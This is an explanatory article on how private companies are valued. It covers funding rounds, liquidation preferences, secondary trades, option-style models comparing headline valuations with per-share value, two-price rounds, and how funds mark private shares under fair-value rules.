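# How private companies are priced, and why secondary valuations can mislead

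## What a private company's price is and how it forms

A private company's shares do not trade on a stock exchange. Founders, employees and investors own them, and an outsider who wants to buy some has to find a willing seller and usually get the company's consent. Private companies still have valuations. A news report may value a software firm at $10 billion, a fund that holds the firm's shares records a value for them in its accounts, and the firm's staff estimate what their pay is worth from the last number they heard. These numbers can differ because each comes from a different event, with its own date, kind of share and terms.

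A listed company is easier to value than a private one because anyone can multiply its last share price, at most a few minutes old, by the number of shares. Trading turns scattered information into a price, a process economists call price discovery. Late-stage private companies, meaning those that have raised money several times and could plausibly list within a few years, can be as large as listed ones but get very little price discovery.

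### Where prices appear, from the first round to the listing

A startup normally gets its first outside price in a primary round, in which the company sells new shares and receives the money. The buyers are mostly venture capital funds. One of them, the lead investor, negotiates a price per share with the founders, and the others usually join at that price. Companies that grow hold another round every year or two and label the rounds Series A, Series B and so on.

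Founders and employees hold common shares, which come last in line for payment and have no special protection. The investors in a round buy preferred shares, which convert to common but carry extra rights, above all a liquidation preference: the sum a preferred holder receives before common holders when someone buys the company or it winds up. A fund that put in $50 million will typically take the first $50 million of a disappointing sale, or convert and share in the proceeds of a good one, whichever pays more. Some late investors also obtain an IPO ratchet, a promise of extra shares if the company lists below an agreed price. (An IPO, or initial public offering, is the share sale with which a company joins an exchange.)

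A private company's headline valuation, the number reported in the news, is its newest share price multiplied by all its shares, including employee options. These options are rights to buy common shares at a fixed price, which employees receive as part of their pay. Investors also call this figure the post-money valuation because it includes the cash just raised. It treats every share as if it carried the newest investor's rights, though most shares do not.

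An American company that pays staff in options also needs a price for its common shares. Under section 409A of the tax code, employees face a heavy tax charge if their options let them buy common shares below their market value on the day of the grant. So the company hires an appraiser, usually once a year and again after a new funding round. The appraiser often starts from the last round's price and lowers it because common shares lack rights that the investors' shares carry and are hard to sell. Nobody trades at the appraised price, and the company has a reason to prefer a low one because it gives new staff options with a lower exercise price.

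The funds that bought the preferred shares must report the value of their holding to their own investors. This reported value is called the mark, and a markdown lowers it. Accounting rules require fair value, the price an orderly sale would fetch on the valuation date. If there is no recent sale, the fund has to estimate it. A fund's net asset value (NAV), often given per share, is its reported assets minus its debts. According to *Risk and Return in Private Equity*, Korteweg's survey of the research, the main obstacles to measuring private returns include that investors do not observe returns at regular intervals and that the valuations funds report are often stale or otherwise biased.

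As the company ages, prices also come from secondary sales, in which an employee or investor sells existing shares and the company receives nothing. The most orderly kind is the tender offer, an organised purchase of shares from employees and investors at one set price. *The Rise of the Secondary Trading of Private Company Shares* (Milanesi, 2019) describes how companies once ran tender offers mainly as one-off events or to establish a reference price before an IPO, and how many then began to repeat them to recruit and keep staff. *Q2 2026 US VC Secondary Market Watch* (Zheng and Wilkins, 2026), a report from the data firm PitchBook, lists twelve startups that announced tender offers in the year to June 2026, worth about $15.9 billion in all.

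Holders can also look for a buyer themselves, through a broker or an online platform. Most startups require board approval for such a sale, and the company or its investors commonly have a right of first refusal, which lets them buy the shares on the terms an outsider has offered. Buyers who cannot get past these hurdles often settle for a stake in a special purpose vehicle (SPV), an entity set up to hold one investment. Its members own part of the SPV, not the shares themselves. Any of these trades can be used to calculate an implied valuation, which is the secondary price multiplied by the total number of the company's shares, regardless of which class was sold. If the seller was an employee with common shares, the implied valuation tends to be below the headline valuation even if opinions of the company haven't changed.

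At the IPO, one price replaces most of these prices. Banks collect orders from large investors and agree on an offer price with the company, and then trading begins. Preferred shares normally convert to common at that point, so the liquidation preferences disappear. Only a fraction of the shares trade at first, because most existing holders have usually agreed not to sell during a lock-up period of some months. If the company is acquired instead, one buyer pays a price for the whole company, and the liquidation preferences determine how the holders divide it.

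### The longer wait

In the 1980s and 1990s companies typically listed at a fairly young age, as the IPO researcher Jay Ritter recalls in Schwab's *Are Initial Public Offerings (IPOs) Worth It?*. By 2026 over 40% of active American unicorns, private companies valued at $1 billion or more, had raised their first venture round more than a decade earlier, according to *The rise of venture capital secondaries* (2026), from the Swiss business school IMD. The ageing is mostly among companies that have not listed, and those that do list can still be young. Milanesi gives a median of about 4.8 years from first venture investment to IPO for the American venture-backed companies that went public in 2018.

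Listings by US venture-backed companies fell from 198 in 2021 to 42 in 2022 and had recovered only to 48 by 2025. IMD attributes this partly to higher interest rates, which lowered the prices of listed companies, and partly to an increase in the valuation a company needs to list credibly, from $100 million in the early 2000s to $10 billion or more today. Ritter similarly points to institutions, which have become a much larger share of IPO buyers over the last 25 years and have less appetite for firms with low revenue. IMD also says that a company that raised money at the 2021 peak may put off listing because a public price would confirm a loss that its private investors have not yet recognised. The company then keeps its old headline valuation because no event has replaced it.

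Waiting for a listing is harder for shareholders. Venture funds have a limited life, typically ten years with possible extensions, and since 2022 American funds have collected about $197 billion more from their investors than they have paid out. Funds and employees who cannot wait sell on the secondary market. Zheng and Wilkins put that market at $121.7 billion for the year to June 2026, though much of the total is an estimate of trades that nobody records. They report that direct sales of company shares have risen in every quarter since late 2024.

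### What an exchange supplies

That sum is still small compared with the total value of the shares outstanding. SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook forecasts cautious improvement for venture-backed IPOs in 2026* (2026) cites a value of more than $4.3 trillion for the companies that remain private unicorns. Even if every secondary trade had been in these companies, less than 3% of that value would have changed hands in a year. The same percentage of a big listed company's shares can change hands in a couple of weeks of ordinary trading.

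Frequent trading matters because every trade can carry information. When someone learns that a product is failing and sells, the price slips and others notice. Frequent trading also depends on people who trade without real information, because an informed investor needs someone to trade with. Black (1986), in *Noise*, argued that trading on noise, meaning things that only look like information, makes markets somewhat inefficient but also makes trading possible, and so lets us observe prices at all. A private share may go months without a trade, and a single trade may then set the price that people quote.

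Traders in listed shares can base prices on what companies disclose. American listed companies publish accounts every quarter and must report major events promptly. Private companies have no such duty to the public. Their larger investors usually negotiate a right to see the accounts, but many buyers in secondary sales do not get that right.

Investors who think a listed share is overpriced can also sell it short, which means borrowing a share, selling it, and hoping to buy it back for less. In *Short-Selling Risk*, Engelberg, Reed and Ringgenberg (2018) found that listed shares are priced less efficiently where short sellers face more risk, such as the lender recalling the share. Private shares have almost no lending market, and the transfer rules would block the sale anyway, so an investor who thinks a private company is overpriced and owns none of its shares can only decline to buy.

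Arbitrage keeps prices for the same thing together. If a share costs $50 in one place and $52 in another, traders buy the cheap one and sell the expensive one until the gap closes. But on the same day, one fund may mark a private company's shares at $50 and another at $42, while an SPV charges its members the equivalent of $70. Nobody can buy at $42 and deliver at $70, so the gap can last for years. IMD notes that this also limits price discovery to the few companies that trade, while the rest stay at values based on old assumptions.

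### Search and bargaining

Economists do have a theory of prices in markets without an exchange, which they call over-the-counter markets. The standard model comes from Duffie, Gârleanu and Pedersen (2005), in *Over-the-Counter Markets*. Their investors are of two kinds, those content to hold an asset and those under pressure to sell, perhaps because they need cash. Holding the asset costs the pressed ones something each year. Investors switch between the two states at random, meet one another at random, and bargain when a pressed owner runs into a willing buyer. The price they settle on is

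P = (1 − q) × S + q × B

where S is the least the seller would accept, B the most the buyer would pay, and q, between 0 and 1, the seller's bargaining power. What makes the model interesting is that S and B depend on the market itself. S is low if another buyer may take a long time to turn up. B is low if the buyer expects the same trouble when the time comes to sell. The result is a price equal to the present value of the asset's income minus an illiquidity discount, and the discount shrinks towards nothing as meetings become very frequent.

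At an interest rate of 5%, the income from an asset that pays 1 a year is worth 20. The prices below use the values from the numerical example of Duffie and colleagues, but leave out dealers and assume that the holding cost of an owner who needs cash equals the whole income. If an investor meets another every two weeks, the formula gives a price of 18.2, a discount of 9%. With one meeting a year, the price is 17.4. If the seller then has a tenth of the bargaining power instead of half, the same asset sells for 16.2, a discount of 19%. The example's assumptions favor sellers, because their need for cash passes after a year on average and they can wait it out.

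*Valuation in Over-The-Counter Markets* (2003), an earlier paper by the same three, is more relevant to private shares, and the abstract of its published version lists private equity among the assets it covers. Under natural conditions, the price falls when fewer people qualify as owners, and requiring board approval for share sales reduces that number. In one of the paper's examples, investors fear delay so much that they offer the same price whatever they know, so their trades reveal none of that information.

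### Sellers who know more than buyers

In the basic search model everyone has the same information. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) examines what happens when sellers know more than buyers, using used cars as the example. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and an owner values a car at its quality. Buyers value any car at one and a half times its quality, so every car should change hands. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all cars have the same price. At a price of 1, only owners of cars of quality 1 or less will sell. The average car on offer then has quality 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who declines to pay 1. At any price, the average quality on offer is at most half the price, so buyers value the average car at no more than three quarters of the price and no car sells.

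An employee selling shares in a private company may know that growth has slowed, so a buyer who can't see the accounts has to offer less to allow for that. But sellers often have other reasons. Zheng and Wilkins describe typical sellers as fund managers near the end of a fund's life and employees who need money for a wedding or a house. A buyer who believes such a reason can pay more. How much the lemons problem lowers a price therefore depends largely on why the seller is selling, which the buyer can seldom check.

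### Optimists and the price

In 1977 the economist Edward Miller made an argument that points the other way. If investors disagree about a share and nobody can sell it short, the pessimists drop out and the optimists set the price. Scheinkman and Xiong (2004), in *Heterogeneous Beliefs, Speculation and Trading in Financial Markets*, put this into a small model. Let investors' estimates of a share's worth spread evenly between m − k and m + k, and let d be the discount they would need, in a market with short selling, to bear the risk of holding the whole supply. With short selling, the price is m − d. Without it, and if k is larger than d, the price is

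m + k − 2√(k × d)

Suppose investors' estimates run from $60 to $140, so that m is 100 and k is 40, and d is 10. The price is $90 with short selling. Without it, the price is $100, and the more optimistic half of investors hold all the shares. If the supply falls to a quarter of its original size, d falls to 2.5. The price then rises to $97.50 with short selling and $120 without it, and in the latter case only the most optimistic quarter of investors hold shares. When short selling is banned, a smaller supply therefore moves the price towards the top of the range of estimates.

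Buyers may pay more than they think the payoffs are worth because they could later resell to someone more optimistic. Michael Harrison and David Kreps showed in 1978 that when short selling is impossible, this right to resell adds value, and competing buyers pay for it.

Tests on listed shares give Miller partial support. *Short-Sale Constraints, Differences of Opinion, and Overvaluation* (Boehme, Danielsen and Sorescu, 2006) found significant overvaluation where strong disagreement and limits on short selling occurred together, and no systematic overvaluation where either was missing. Doukas, Kim and Pantzalis (2006) found no support for the argument. Private shares seem to combine strong disagreement with limits on short selling. But Miller assumes that optimists are free to buy, and a board that vets buyers keeps some of them out. That weakens the effect for shares sold directly, though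 perhaps less for SPVs, which are easier to get into.

In a single trade, search costs and suspicion can lower the price while optimism and scarcity raise it. Theory alone is not enough to determine which effect is stronger for a particular company.

### Three meanings of "true price"

Calling a valuation misleading means comparing it with something, and people who argue about private prices often have different comparisons in mind. For example, a share might have a one-in-four chance of paying $200 in a good IPO and otherwise pay $40 in a poor sale. Its expected payoff is $80, ignoring interest and any reward for risk. An owner who needs cash this month finds one buyer the board will accept and sells for $65. Two years later, the share pays either $200 or $40.

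The $65 is what the share would sell for today. Fair value is meant to estimate this price, which is the one that matters to somebody who has to sell. The $80 is what the share's expected payoffs are worth. Model value is calculated this way, from the share's payoff in each possible outcome and the odds one assumes, and a patient investor cares more about it than about today's bids. The share's eventual worth is known only afterwards and depends on the date chosen, because the offer price, the first day's close and the price after the lock-up can differ a good deal.

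The three can differ widely even when no one has made a mistake, and in venture capital they usually do. Korteweg reports a study of American startups that received their first early-stage money between 1985 and 2009. About 55% lost money for their investors, while the 6% that returned more than five times the investment produced roughly half of the total gross return. Even if investors had priced each company exactly at its expected payoff, most of the prices would have looked too high in hindsight, and a few far too low. A single IPO above or below the last private round is therefore weak evidence of whether that round's price was reasonable. Judging such prices by their outcomes requires a large number of companies, including those that never went public.

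## From a funding round's headline valuation to the value of each share

The headline valuation applies the price from the latest funding round to every share the company has:

headline valuation = price of the newest share × all shares, options included

*Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2017) documents the case of the payments company Square. In October 2014, Square raised $150 million by selling 9.7 million Series E preferred shares at $15.46 each. Multiplying that price by the roughly 388 million shares it then had gave a headline valuation of $6.0 billion, which the financial press reported as Square's worth. The new investors had bought only 2.5% of the shares.

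The multiplication is correct only if all shares are alike, and Square had seven classes. A Series E holder was promised at least $15.46 per share if another company bought Square, and at least $18.56 of stock per share if Square listed. Both claims ranked ahead of everyone else's. An employee with common shares had neither promise. The $15.46 price included these guarantees, but the formula applied it to 378 million shares that lacked them.

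The formula also counts options the company has set aside for future staff but not yet granted. Square had about 19 million of these, which added $300 million to its headline valuation. Nobody owned them, and reserving more of them does not make a company more valuable.

### What the newest investors get for their price

When another company buys the startup, holders of ordinary preferred shares choose between their liquidation preference and conversion. For investors who put in I dollars at a headline valuation of P, and whose claim ranks first, the payoff from a sale at X dollars is the larger of two amounts:

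(I ÷ P) × X, or the smaller of I and X

Investors who paid $100 million for a tenth of a company therefore get $100 million if it sells for between $100 million and $1 billion, and a tenth of the proceeds if it sells for more.

Most contracts require preferred shareholders to convert to common shares when the company lists above a minimum size, even if they lose money by converting. A standard preferred share therefore protects its holder in a sale but not in such a listing, unless the investor negotiates for more protection.

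Seniority puts the newest investors ahead of earlier investors and common holders. It matters when a company sells for less than its total preferences. Suppose preferences total $800 million and the company sells for $400 million. If all preferred holders rank equally, each gets back half of its claim. If the newest investors rank first with a claim of $300 million, they get all of it, and the other preferred holders get back a fifth of their claims.

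Some investors get a liquidation preference larger than the amount they invested. The advertising technology company AppNexus, for example, promised one class of investors twice their money. Participation rights let holders collect their preference and then share in what is left as though they had also converted to common stock.

An IPO ratchet protects investors in an IPO, which an ordinary liquidation preference does not. If their shares would be worth less than a promised sum, they receive extra shares to make up the difference, which dilutes the other shareholders. Investors can get similar protection by exempting their shares from forced conversion in a small or low-priced IPO. Practitioners told Gornall and Strebulaev that a company may find it difficult to list while some preferred shares remain unconverted, so the exemption works as a veto. SpaceX at one point gave all its preferred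 shareholders this exemption for any IPO that valued the company below $6 billion.

Gornall and Strebulaev calculated what these rights would pay in bad outcomes at 135 American unicorns. If another company bought the median unicorn for a quarter of its headline valuation, the newest investors would get all their money back, and common holders would receive 91% less per share than those investors had paid. In an IPO at the same value, the newest investors would lose 70% and common holders 76%.

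### An example company

This example uses the price of one class of shares in a fictional company to value the others. The company has 60 million common shares and options, 30 million earlier preferred shares with a preference of $10 each, and 10 million Series E shares, which it has just sold for $50 each. Series E ranks first and has a money-back preference of $50 per share. Multiplying $50 by all 100 million shares and options gives a headline valuation of $5.0 billion.

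Suppose the company has three possible futures: it lists at a value of $12 billion (25% probability), another company buys it for $1.5 billion (40%), or it fails and holders get nothing (35%). These are risk-neutral probabilities, meaning they already include the reward investors want for bearing risk, so a share's value today is its average payoff weighted by these probabilities. For simplicity, the interest rate is zero and an option counts as a full share.

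In the $12 billion listing, every preferred class converts and all shares receive $120 each. In the $1.5 billion sale, Series E holders would get $15 a share by converting, so they take their $50 preference instead, a total of $500 million. The remaining $1.0 billion is split among the other 90 million shares, at $11.11 each. The earlier preferred holders convert because $11.11 is more than their $10 preference.

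| | $12bn listing (25%) | $1.5bn sale (40%) | Failure (35%) | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series E share | $120 | $50 | $0 | $50.00 |
| Earlier preferred share | $120 | $11.11 | $0 | $34.44 |
| Common share or option | $120 | $11.11 | $0 | $34.44 |
| Whole company | $12bn | $1.5bn | $0 | $3.6bn |

The Series E investors paid a fair price, yet the headline valuation is 39% above the company's model value of $3.6 billion. If all 100 million shares had equal rights, each would be worth $36. The preference adds $14 to the value of each Series E share and subtracts $1.56 from each of the others, a transfer of $140 million. The headline overstates the company's value by ten times as much, $1.4 billion, because the formula includes the extra $14 for every share, although only the 10 million Series E shares have the preference.

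An analyst would normally know the $50 that investors paid per share and have to find the company's $3.6 billion value. One way is to try different company values while keeping the odds fixed and the good exit eight times as large as the middling one. If the company were worth $5.0 billion, the two exits would be about $16.7 billion and $2.1 billion, and a Series E share would be worth $61.67. If the company were worth $3.0 billion, the share would be worth $45, and at $3.6 billion it would be worth $50.

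### The option-style model

Gornall and Strebulaev do the same search with a continuous range of futures instead of three. They start with each company's certificate of incorporation, the charter it files with its state, which sets out the rights of each class of shares. Lawyers and law students coded the terms, and the two economists used them to calculate what each class would receive at any exit value. When one class converts, the amounts left for the others change, so the program repeats the calculation until no class would gain by changing its choice.

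The calculation also requires assumptions about the exit. The company's value moves at random, as a share price does in the Black–Scholes formula for options, with a volatility of 90% a year. Earlier studies of venture investments had estimated between 88% and 130%. For comparison, Nasdaq companies worth more than $1 billion had a volatility of 32% between 2011 and 2016. The time to exit is also random and averages four years, and the chance of an exit is the same every month, however long the company has waited. The chance that the exit is an IPO rather than a sale rises with the company's value, from zero at $32 million to 65% at $1 billion and 85% just below $100 billion. The interest rate is 2.5%.

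The equation to solve is

I = E[e^(−rT) × f(X_T)], where X_T = X_0 × e^(σ√T × Z + (r − σ²/2) × T)

Here, I is the sum the new investors paid, T is the time to exit, X_T is the company's value at that time, and f is the rule that turns an exit value into the new investors' payoff. The interest rate is r, the volatility is σ, Z is a random draw from a bell curve, and E is the average over all outcomes. The only unknown is X_0, the company's value today. The program finds the X_0 that makes the new investors' claim worth what they paid, then uses it to price each of the other share classes in the same way. Gornall and Strebulaev call the result fair value, but it is a model value, not an estimate of what a sale would fetch.

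Guarantees matter so much partly because company values are highly volatile. Under the assumed odds, a few enormous successes raise average growth to the interest rate, but the median company loses 85% of its value within five years.

Gornall and Strebulaev priced the terms one by one for a typical unicorn that raises $100 million at a headline valuation of $1 billion, with 5% of its shares set aside as ungranted options. The table shows the model value under different terms.

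| Terms of the newest shares | Model value of the company | Headline too high by |
|---|---|---|
| Money back in a sale, equal rank with earlier investors | $771m | 30% |
| The same, but senior to earlier investors | $736m | 36% |
| Twice the money back in a sale | $514m | 94% |
| Participation without a cap | $652m | 53% |
| IPO ratchet, money back | $639m | 56% |
| IPO ratchet, 25% return | $572m | 75% |
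| Veto over any IPO below the round's price | $646m | 55% |
| Ordinary terms, but a round of $400m | $874m | 14% |

Even with the simplest terms, the headline valuation is 30% too high, though about seven percentage points of that come from the ungranted options. A larger round reduces the error because the new price then applies directly to more of the company.

### Results for 135 unicorns

In the published version of the study, *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality* (2020), headline valuations averaged 48% above model value and overstated the value of common shares by 56%. By the model's estimates, 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion and so were not unicorns. The most recent investors held an IPO ratchet in 15% of the companies, a veto over low-priced IPOs in 24%, and seniority to all other investors in 30%.

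The gap between headline and model value varies widely between companies. In the 2017 version, which lists companies individually and has slightly different averages, Uber's headline valuation was only 12% above the model value and Airbnb's 15%, because their newest investors had few extra rights. Snap's was 5% above, since its last private rounds gave investors no liquidation preference. More than a dozen companies had headline valuations over double the model value.

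Square's Series E round gave it a headline valuation of $6.0 billion, but a model that values each class of share separately put the company at $2.2 billion. The model valued a Series E share at the $15.46 investors paid, a Series D share at $7.17 and a common share at $5.62. Thirteen months later, Square listed at $9 a share. A ratchet in the Series E terms then entitled holders to about two common shares for each Series E share they had bought, and the extra shares were worth $93 million.

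The IPO valued Square at $2.66 billion before the new money, close to the model's figure. That comparison makes the model look more accurate than it was, because $2.66 billion at $9 a share implies only about 296 million shares, not 388 million. Per share, $9 was 60% above the model's value for common and 42% below the Series E price. The model came closer than the headline valuation, but a year of news separated the funding round from the IPO, and one company is weak evidence.

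The terms of a round can also make a company's headline valuation rise while its value falls. SpaceX sold Series C shares at $3.00 in March 2007 and Series D shares at $3.88 in August 2008, after a third failed launch and during a financial crisis. Its headline valuation rose by 36%. But the Series D investors were promised twice their money in a sale, ahead of everyone else, and with that promise priced in, the model value had fallen by 67%. The headline valuation was about four times the model value. Gornall and Strebulaev do not accuse SpaceX of deliberately inflating its valuation, since struggling companies may have to offer such terms to raise any money.

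The gap between headline and model value has some power to predict how well a company exits. Among the 44 companies in the sample that had been sold, listed or closed by August 2017, the 20% with the worst exits had headline valuations 79% above model value on average, compared with 43% for the 20% with the best exits. That fits the idea that struggling companies offer generous terms to keep the headline up, but with only 44 companies, the size of the effect is uncertain.

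Agarwal, Barber and colleagues, in *Do investors overvalue startups?*, applied a similar model to startup shares held by mutual funds. They estimated that the newest and most senior share was worth 48% more than the junior shares in the funds' portfolios, yet the funds valued the two almost alike. This agrees with Gornall and Strebulaev's findings, but the two models share assumptions, so the agreement does not show that those assumptions are right.

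### How much rests on the assumptions

In *Do Investors Overvalue Startups?*, a set of conference comments on the paper by Agarwal and colleagues, Sialm (2024) questioned three of those assumptions. A volatility of 90% may be too high for the mature startups that mutual funds buy, exits depend on how a company is doing rather than happening at random, and the price of the latest round may not be fair.

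Gornall and Strebulaev found that the median headline valuation in their sample was 37% too high if they assumed 90% volatility, and 34% too high at either 50% or 110%. Higher volatility makes investors more likely to need their preference but leaves less money to pay it, and the two effects roughly cancel. The average error rises to 77% at 50% volatility. Headline valuations are therefore still too high if volatility is lower, though the figure for a particular company would change.

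Exit assumptions matter more. The median error falls to 29% if companies take eight years on average to exit instead of four, and to 28% if later financings strip investors of their preferences a quarter of the time. It falls to 27% if investors never block a low IPO, and to 23% if companies always choose between a sale and an IPO in the way that suits common holders. None of these changes brings the error near zero. They also do not fully answer Sialm, because they change the speed and type of exits without letting good and bad companies exit at different times.

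The example company's Series E price is consistent with more than one value for the company, a problem that changing the volatility does not reveal. If the middle outcome were a sale at $3 billion instead of $1.5 billion, converting would bring Series E holders $30 a share, so they would still take their $50, and a Series E share would still be worth $50 today. The other shares would receive $27.78 in that sale and be worth $41.11 today, making the company worth $4.2 billion. The headline is therefore 39% too high if the middle outcome is a $1.5 billion sale and 19% too high if it is a $3 billion sale, but the Series E price is the same in both cases and cannot show which is right. Gornall and Strebulaev resolve this by assuming that the growth of company values follows a bell curve, which is a reasonable description of venture returns in general but possibly a poor one of a given company.

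The estimate of the company's value depends on the round price being fair. Sialm notes that a company may have to sell new shares at a discount because buyers cannot easily resell them. If a Series E share in the example were really worth $55 and the investors paid $50, the company would be worth $4.2 billion with the original odds and the same eight-to-one exits. The price could also be too high. In a market without short selling, the most optimistic investors may win the round, and if they overpaid by $5, the company would be worth $3.0 billion. An error of about 10% in the share price becomes an error of about 17% in the company's value because the part of the Series E price that comes from the preference stays fixed, so the whole error falls on the rest.

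The ranking of the share classes is therefore much more certain than the dollar figures. Under any of these assumptions, a common share is worth no more than the newest preferred share, and usually a good deal less. Determining whether the example company is worth $3.6 billion or $4.2 billion requires other evidence.

### Tax appraisals of common shares

Section 409A appraisals of common shares often use the same option mathematics, and they tend to produce low values. A sample report by the appraisal provider eShares, which Gornall and Strebulaev cite, implied that the newest preferred price at the median Series C company was 186% above the value of a common share. In their own sample of unicorns, the median gap was 41%. The companies are at different stages, but the difference between the two figures is so large that stage probably doesn't explain all of it.

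An appraisal that is too low carries little risk for the company, because the tax authority accepts a recent independent appraisal unless it is grossly unreasonable. In the example company, a common share has a model value of $34.44. A 20% discount for being hard to sell would reduce the appraised price to $27.55, little more than half of what Series E investors paid. Some appraisers also include ungranted options in the share count, which lowers the value per share further.

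Exercise prices tend to be low, but many options Square granted around the time of its 2014 round had an exercise price of $9.11, well above the model's $5.62 for a common share and almost equal to the later IPO price. Gornall and Strebulaev put the value of one of those options at $2.85. An employee who used the common rule of thumb of subtracting the exercise price from the Series E price would have gotten more than twice that.

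An appraisal is done for tax purposes. An outsider should read it as a cautious estimate of what a common share was worth on one date, and should not multiply it by the total number of shares to value the company.

### Rounds sold at two prices

Since late 2025, some startups have sold shares at two prices in what is practically one round. In December 2025, the venture firm Sequoia invested in the AI startup Serval at a valuation below $400 million, according to The Currency's *The fundraising tactic AI startups are using to juice valuations*. Days later, Serval announced a valuation above $1 billion. Starcloud, which plans data centers in space, announced $170 million of funding at a $1.1 billion valuation in March 2026. Newcomer's *AI Frenzy Brings Dual Valuation Deals into the Mainstream* reports, citing two people familiar with the deal, that the lead investor, Benchmark, had bought the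 first part of the round by itself at a $250 million valuation.

A hypothetical startup has 80 million shares. A well-known fund buys 20 million new shares at $2, and a week later other investors buy 5 million at $4. The company now has 105 million shares and announces a valuation of $420 million, or $4 a share. But together the investors paid $60 million for 25 million shares, an average of $2.40 each, which would value the company at $252 million. EquityZen, a marketplace for private shares, calls this the blended valuation and considers it the truer one.

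The average is a better guide than the headline but still a rough one. A famous fund's name helps a startup hire and sell, so the startup accepts a low price partly in return for the endorsement, and later investors may pay more because the fund has already invested. A real event between the two sales can also justify a rise. Foley & Lardner's *The Art of the Two-Step*, by the venture lawyer Louis Lehot, gives a new partnership or a successful product release as examples. A fourfold rise within days is harder to explain that way. EquityZen also warns that the higher price can raise the exercise price of employees' new options.

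Estimates of how common this is disagree. Lehot cites a count by Carta, which runs share registers for startups, of 20 such deals in six to twelve months. Newcomer quotes an investor, Weston Moyer, who has seen them in about a quarter of recent deals, and says six other early-stage investors gave similar answers, while a Sequoia partner says they are rare. These accounts can all be right, because 20 deals are a tiny share of the almost 15,000 US venture financings in 2025 reported in WilmerHale's *2026 Venture Capital Report* (2026), while Moyer and the others mostly look at startups that many funds want. For a sought-after young AI company, it is worth asking whether the lead investor paid the announced price.

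### Deal terms in 2025 and 2026

Gornall and Strebulaev studied funding rounds up to early 2017. Several law firms have since published the terms of rounds they work on, and most of these terms have become more favorable to companies. In Wilson Sonsini's *The Entrepreneurs Report* (2026), the share of Series B and later rounds that made new investors senior to earlier ones fell from 30% in 2022 to 21% in 2025 and 16% in the first half of 2026. Participation fell from 9% of all rounds in 2022 to 3%. In Cooley's *Q3 2026 Venture Financing Report* (2026), 97.5% of 162 deals had a preference equal to the money invested and 98.1% had no participation. According to Carta's *State of Private Markets* (2026), preferences and participation rights are also near multi-year lows.

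WilmerHale's clients got somewhat harsher terms. In 2025, 5% of their rounds after a company's first had preferences of one and a half to two times the investment, 11% had participation, and 13% had dividends that accumulate and add to the preference. The firms act for different clients and count different stages, so the trend within each survey is more reliable than the level.

Pay-to-play provisions take rights away from existing investors who do not join a later round, usually by converting their preferred shares into common. Conversion removes the preference on those shares, which benefits the common holders. These provisions appeared in 11.1% of Cooley's deals in the third quarter of 2026, the highest share since it began reporting in 2014.

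Companies also get better terms in good times. Wilson Sonsini found senior preferences in 12% of up rounds in 2025 but in 46% of down rounds, where the share price is lower than in the previous round. More than 95% of its later-stage rounds in the second quarter of 2026 were up rounds. Companies that raised money in harder conditions still have the terms they accepted then, because a preference normally lasts until the holder converts. There are probably many such companies, since JD Supra's *Q3 2025 Venture Beacon* (2025) reports that over 28% of rounds at Series C and later were down rounds in that quarter.

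The main finding of 2017 to 2020, that an ordinary money-back preference is enough to put the headline above model value, still holds because it follows from the formula. The 48% average probably no longer describes new rounds. With ordinary terms, Gornall and Strebulaev's typical unicorn had a headline 30% too high, and large companies with few special rights, such as Uber and Airbnb, were nearer to 10% or 15%. For a company that raised money on good terms in 2025 or 2026, a gap of 10% to 30% is a sensible starting guess. The gap may well be far larger for a company that had to raise money in a down round.

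The guess is least reliable for companies close to listing, because IPO ratchets and vetoes over low-priced IPOs matter most for them, and Wilson Sonsini and WilmerHale do not report how many investors got these terms. When Gornall and Strebulaev added such a veto to the ten most valuable private companies in their sample, the average error rose from 23% to 70%. A company's certificate of incorporation, which is public, often shows whether its investors have these terms, but side letters between a company and a single investor stay private.

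## How funds value private shares, and when they mark them down

A fund that buys preferred shares in a funding round must keep valuing them until it sells. A mutual fund needs a value every day, because its investors buy and redeem at net asset value (NAV), while a venture fund usually reports once a quarter. The company may not sell more shares for two years, so for most of that time the fund's managers have to estimate the value themselves. Accounting rules define what they must estimate but leave much of the method open.

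### The rules

ASC 820 is the American accounting standard for fair value, the price an orderly sale would fetch on the measurement date. That price depends on neither what the fund paid nor what it hopes to get in an IPO. Venture funds often apply the standard through the guidelines of the IPEV Board, an independent body of fund managers, fund investors and service providers. The latest edition was published in December 2025 (IPEV, 2025) and applies to quarters beginning in April 2026 or later, according to *IPEV Guideline Updates* (Snook and Lewis, 2026). KPMG (2026) points to an amended sentence that requires the valuer to assume a sale on the measurement date even if nobody intends to sell. A manager therefore can't justify keeping an old mark by saying that the fund doesn't plan to sell soon.

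Mutual funds also come under Rule 2a-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator. According to the SEC's guide to the rule, *Good Faith Determinations of Fair Value*, a fund must use a market quotation if one is readily available. Only an unadjusted quoted price in an active market for the identical investment counts. Private shares have no such price, so the fund's board must determine their fair value in good faith.

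Under the rule, a fund's board may appoint a "valuation designee", generally the firm that manages the fund, which usually does most of the work under the board's oversight. The people who chose an investment may therefore also value it. The designee must select, review and test valuation methods, but the rule doesn't specify which tests to use or how often to run them. The board gets a written report at least once a year and prompt notice of any material error in the NAV. Two careful funds can follow the rule and still value the same share differently.

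In September 2026 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting standards, changed part of the standard to require investment funds to consider contractual limits on selling a share, such as a promise not to sell during a lock-up, when they value it. Funds must also disclose the size of the resulting discount, according to the Journal of Accountancy. According to KPMG, the change takes effect for fiscal years beginning after December 15, 2027, and funds may adopt it early. In the meantime, two funds may value the same restricted share differently because only one has adopted the change.

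### Starting from the last round

On the day a fund buys into an orderly round, fair value is the price it paid. The managers calibrate their valuation method to that price by choosing assumptions that make the method reproduce it. On later dates they keep the method and update its inputs.

Suppose a fund buys into a software company at 20 times yearly revenue, when similar listed companies trade at 16 times. The private company is 25% more expensive, perhaps because it is growing faster. Six months later, the listed companies trade at 12 times revenue. If the comparison is otherwise unchanged, the fund's managers apply the same 25% premium and get 15 times. If revenue has grown by 10% in the meantime, the company's value has fallen by 17.5%. According to KPMG, valuers following the IPEV guidelines should work forward from the purchase in this way, rather than start again each quarter with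 a group of listed companies and a discount. It should be unusual for their assumptions never to change.

According to Lincoln International's *Q&A* on the guidelines, funds used to treat the price of a recent round as fair value for a year after investing. The 2025 edition states that this price is "not a default".

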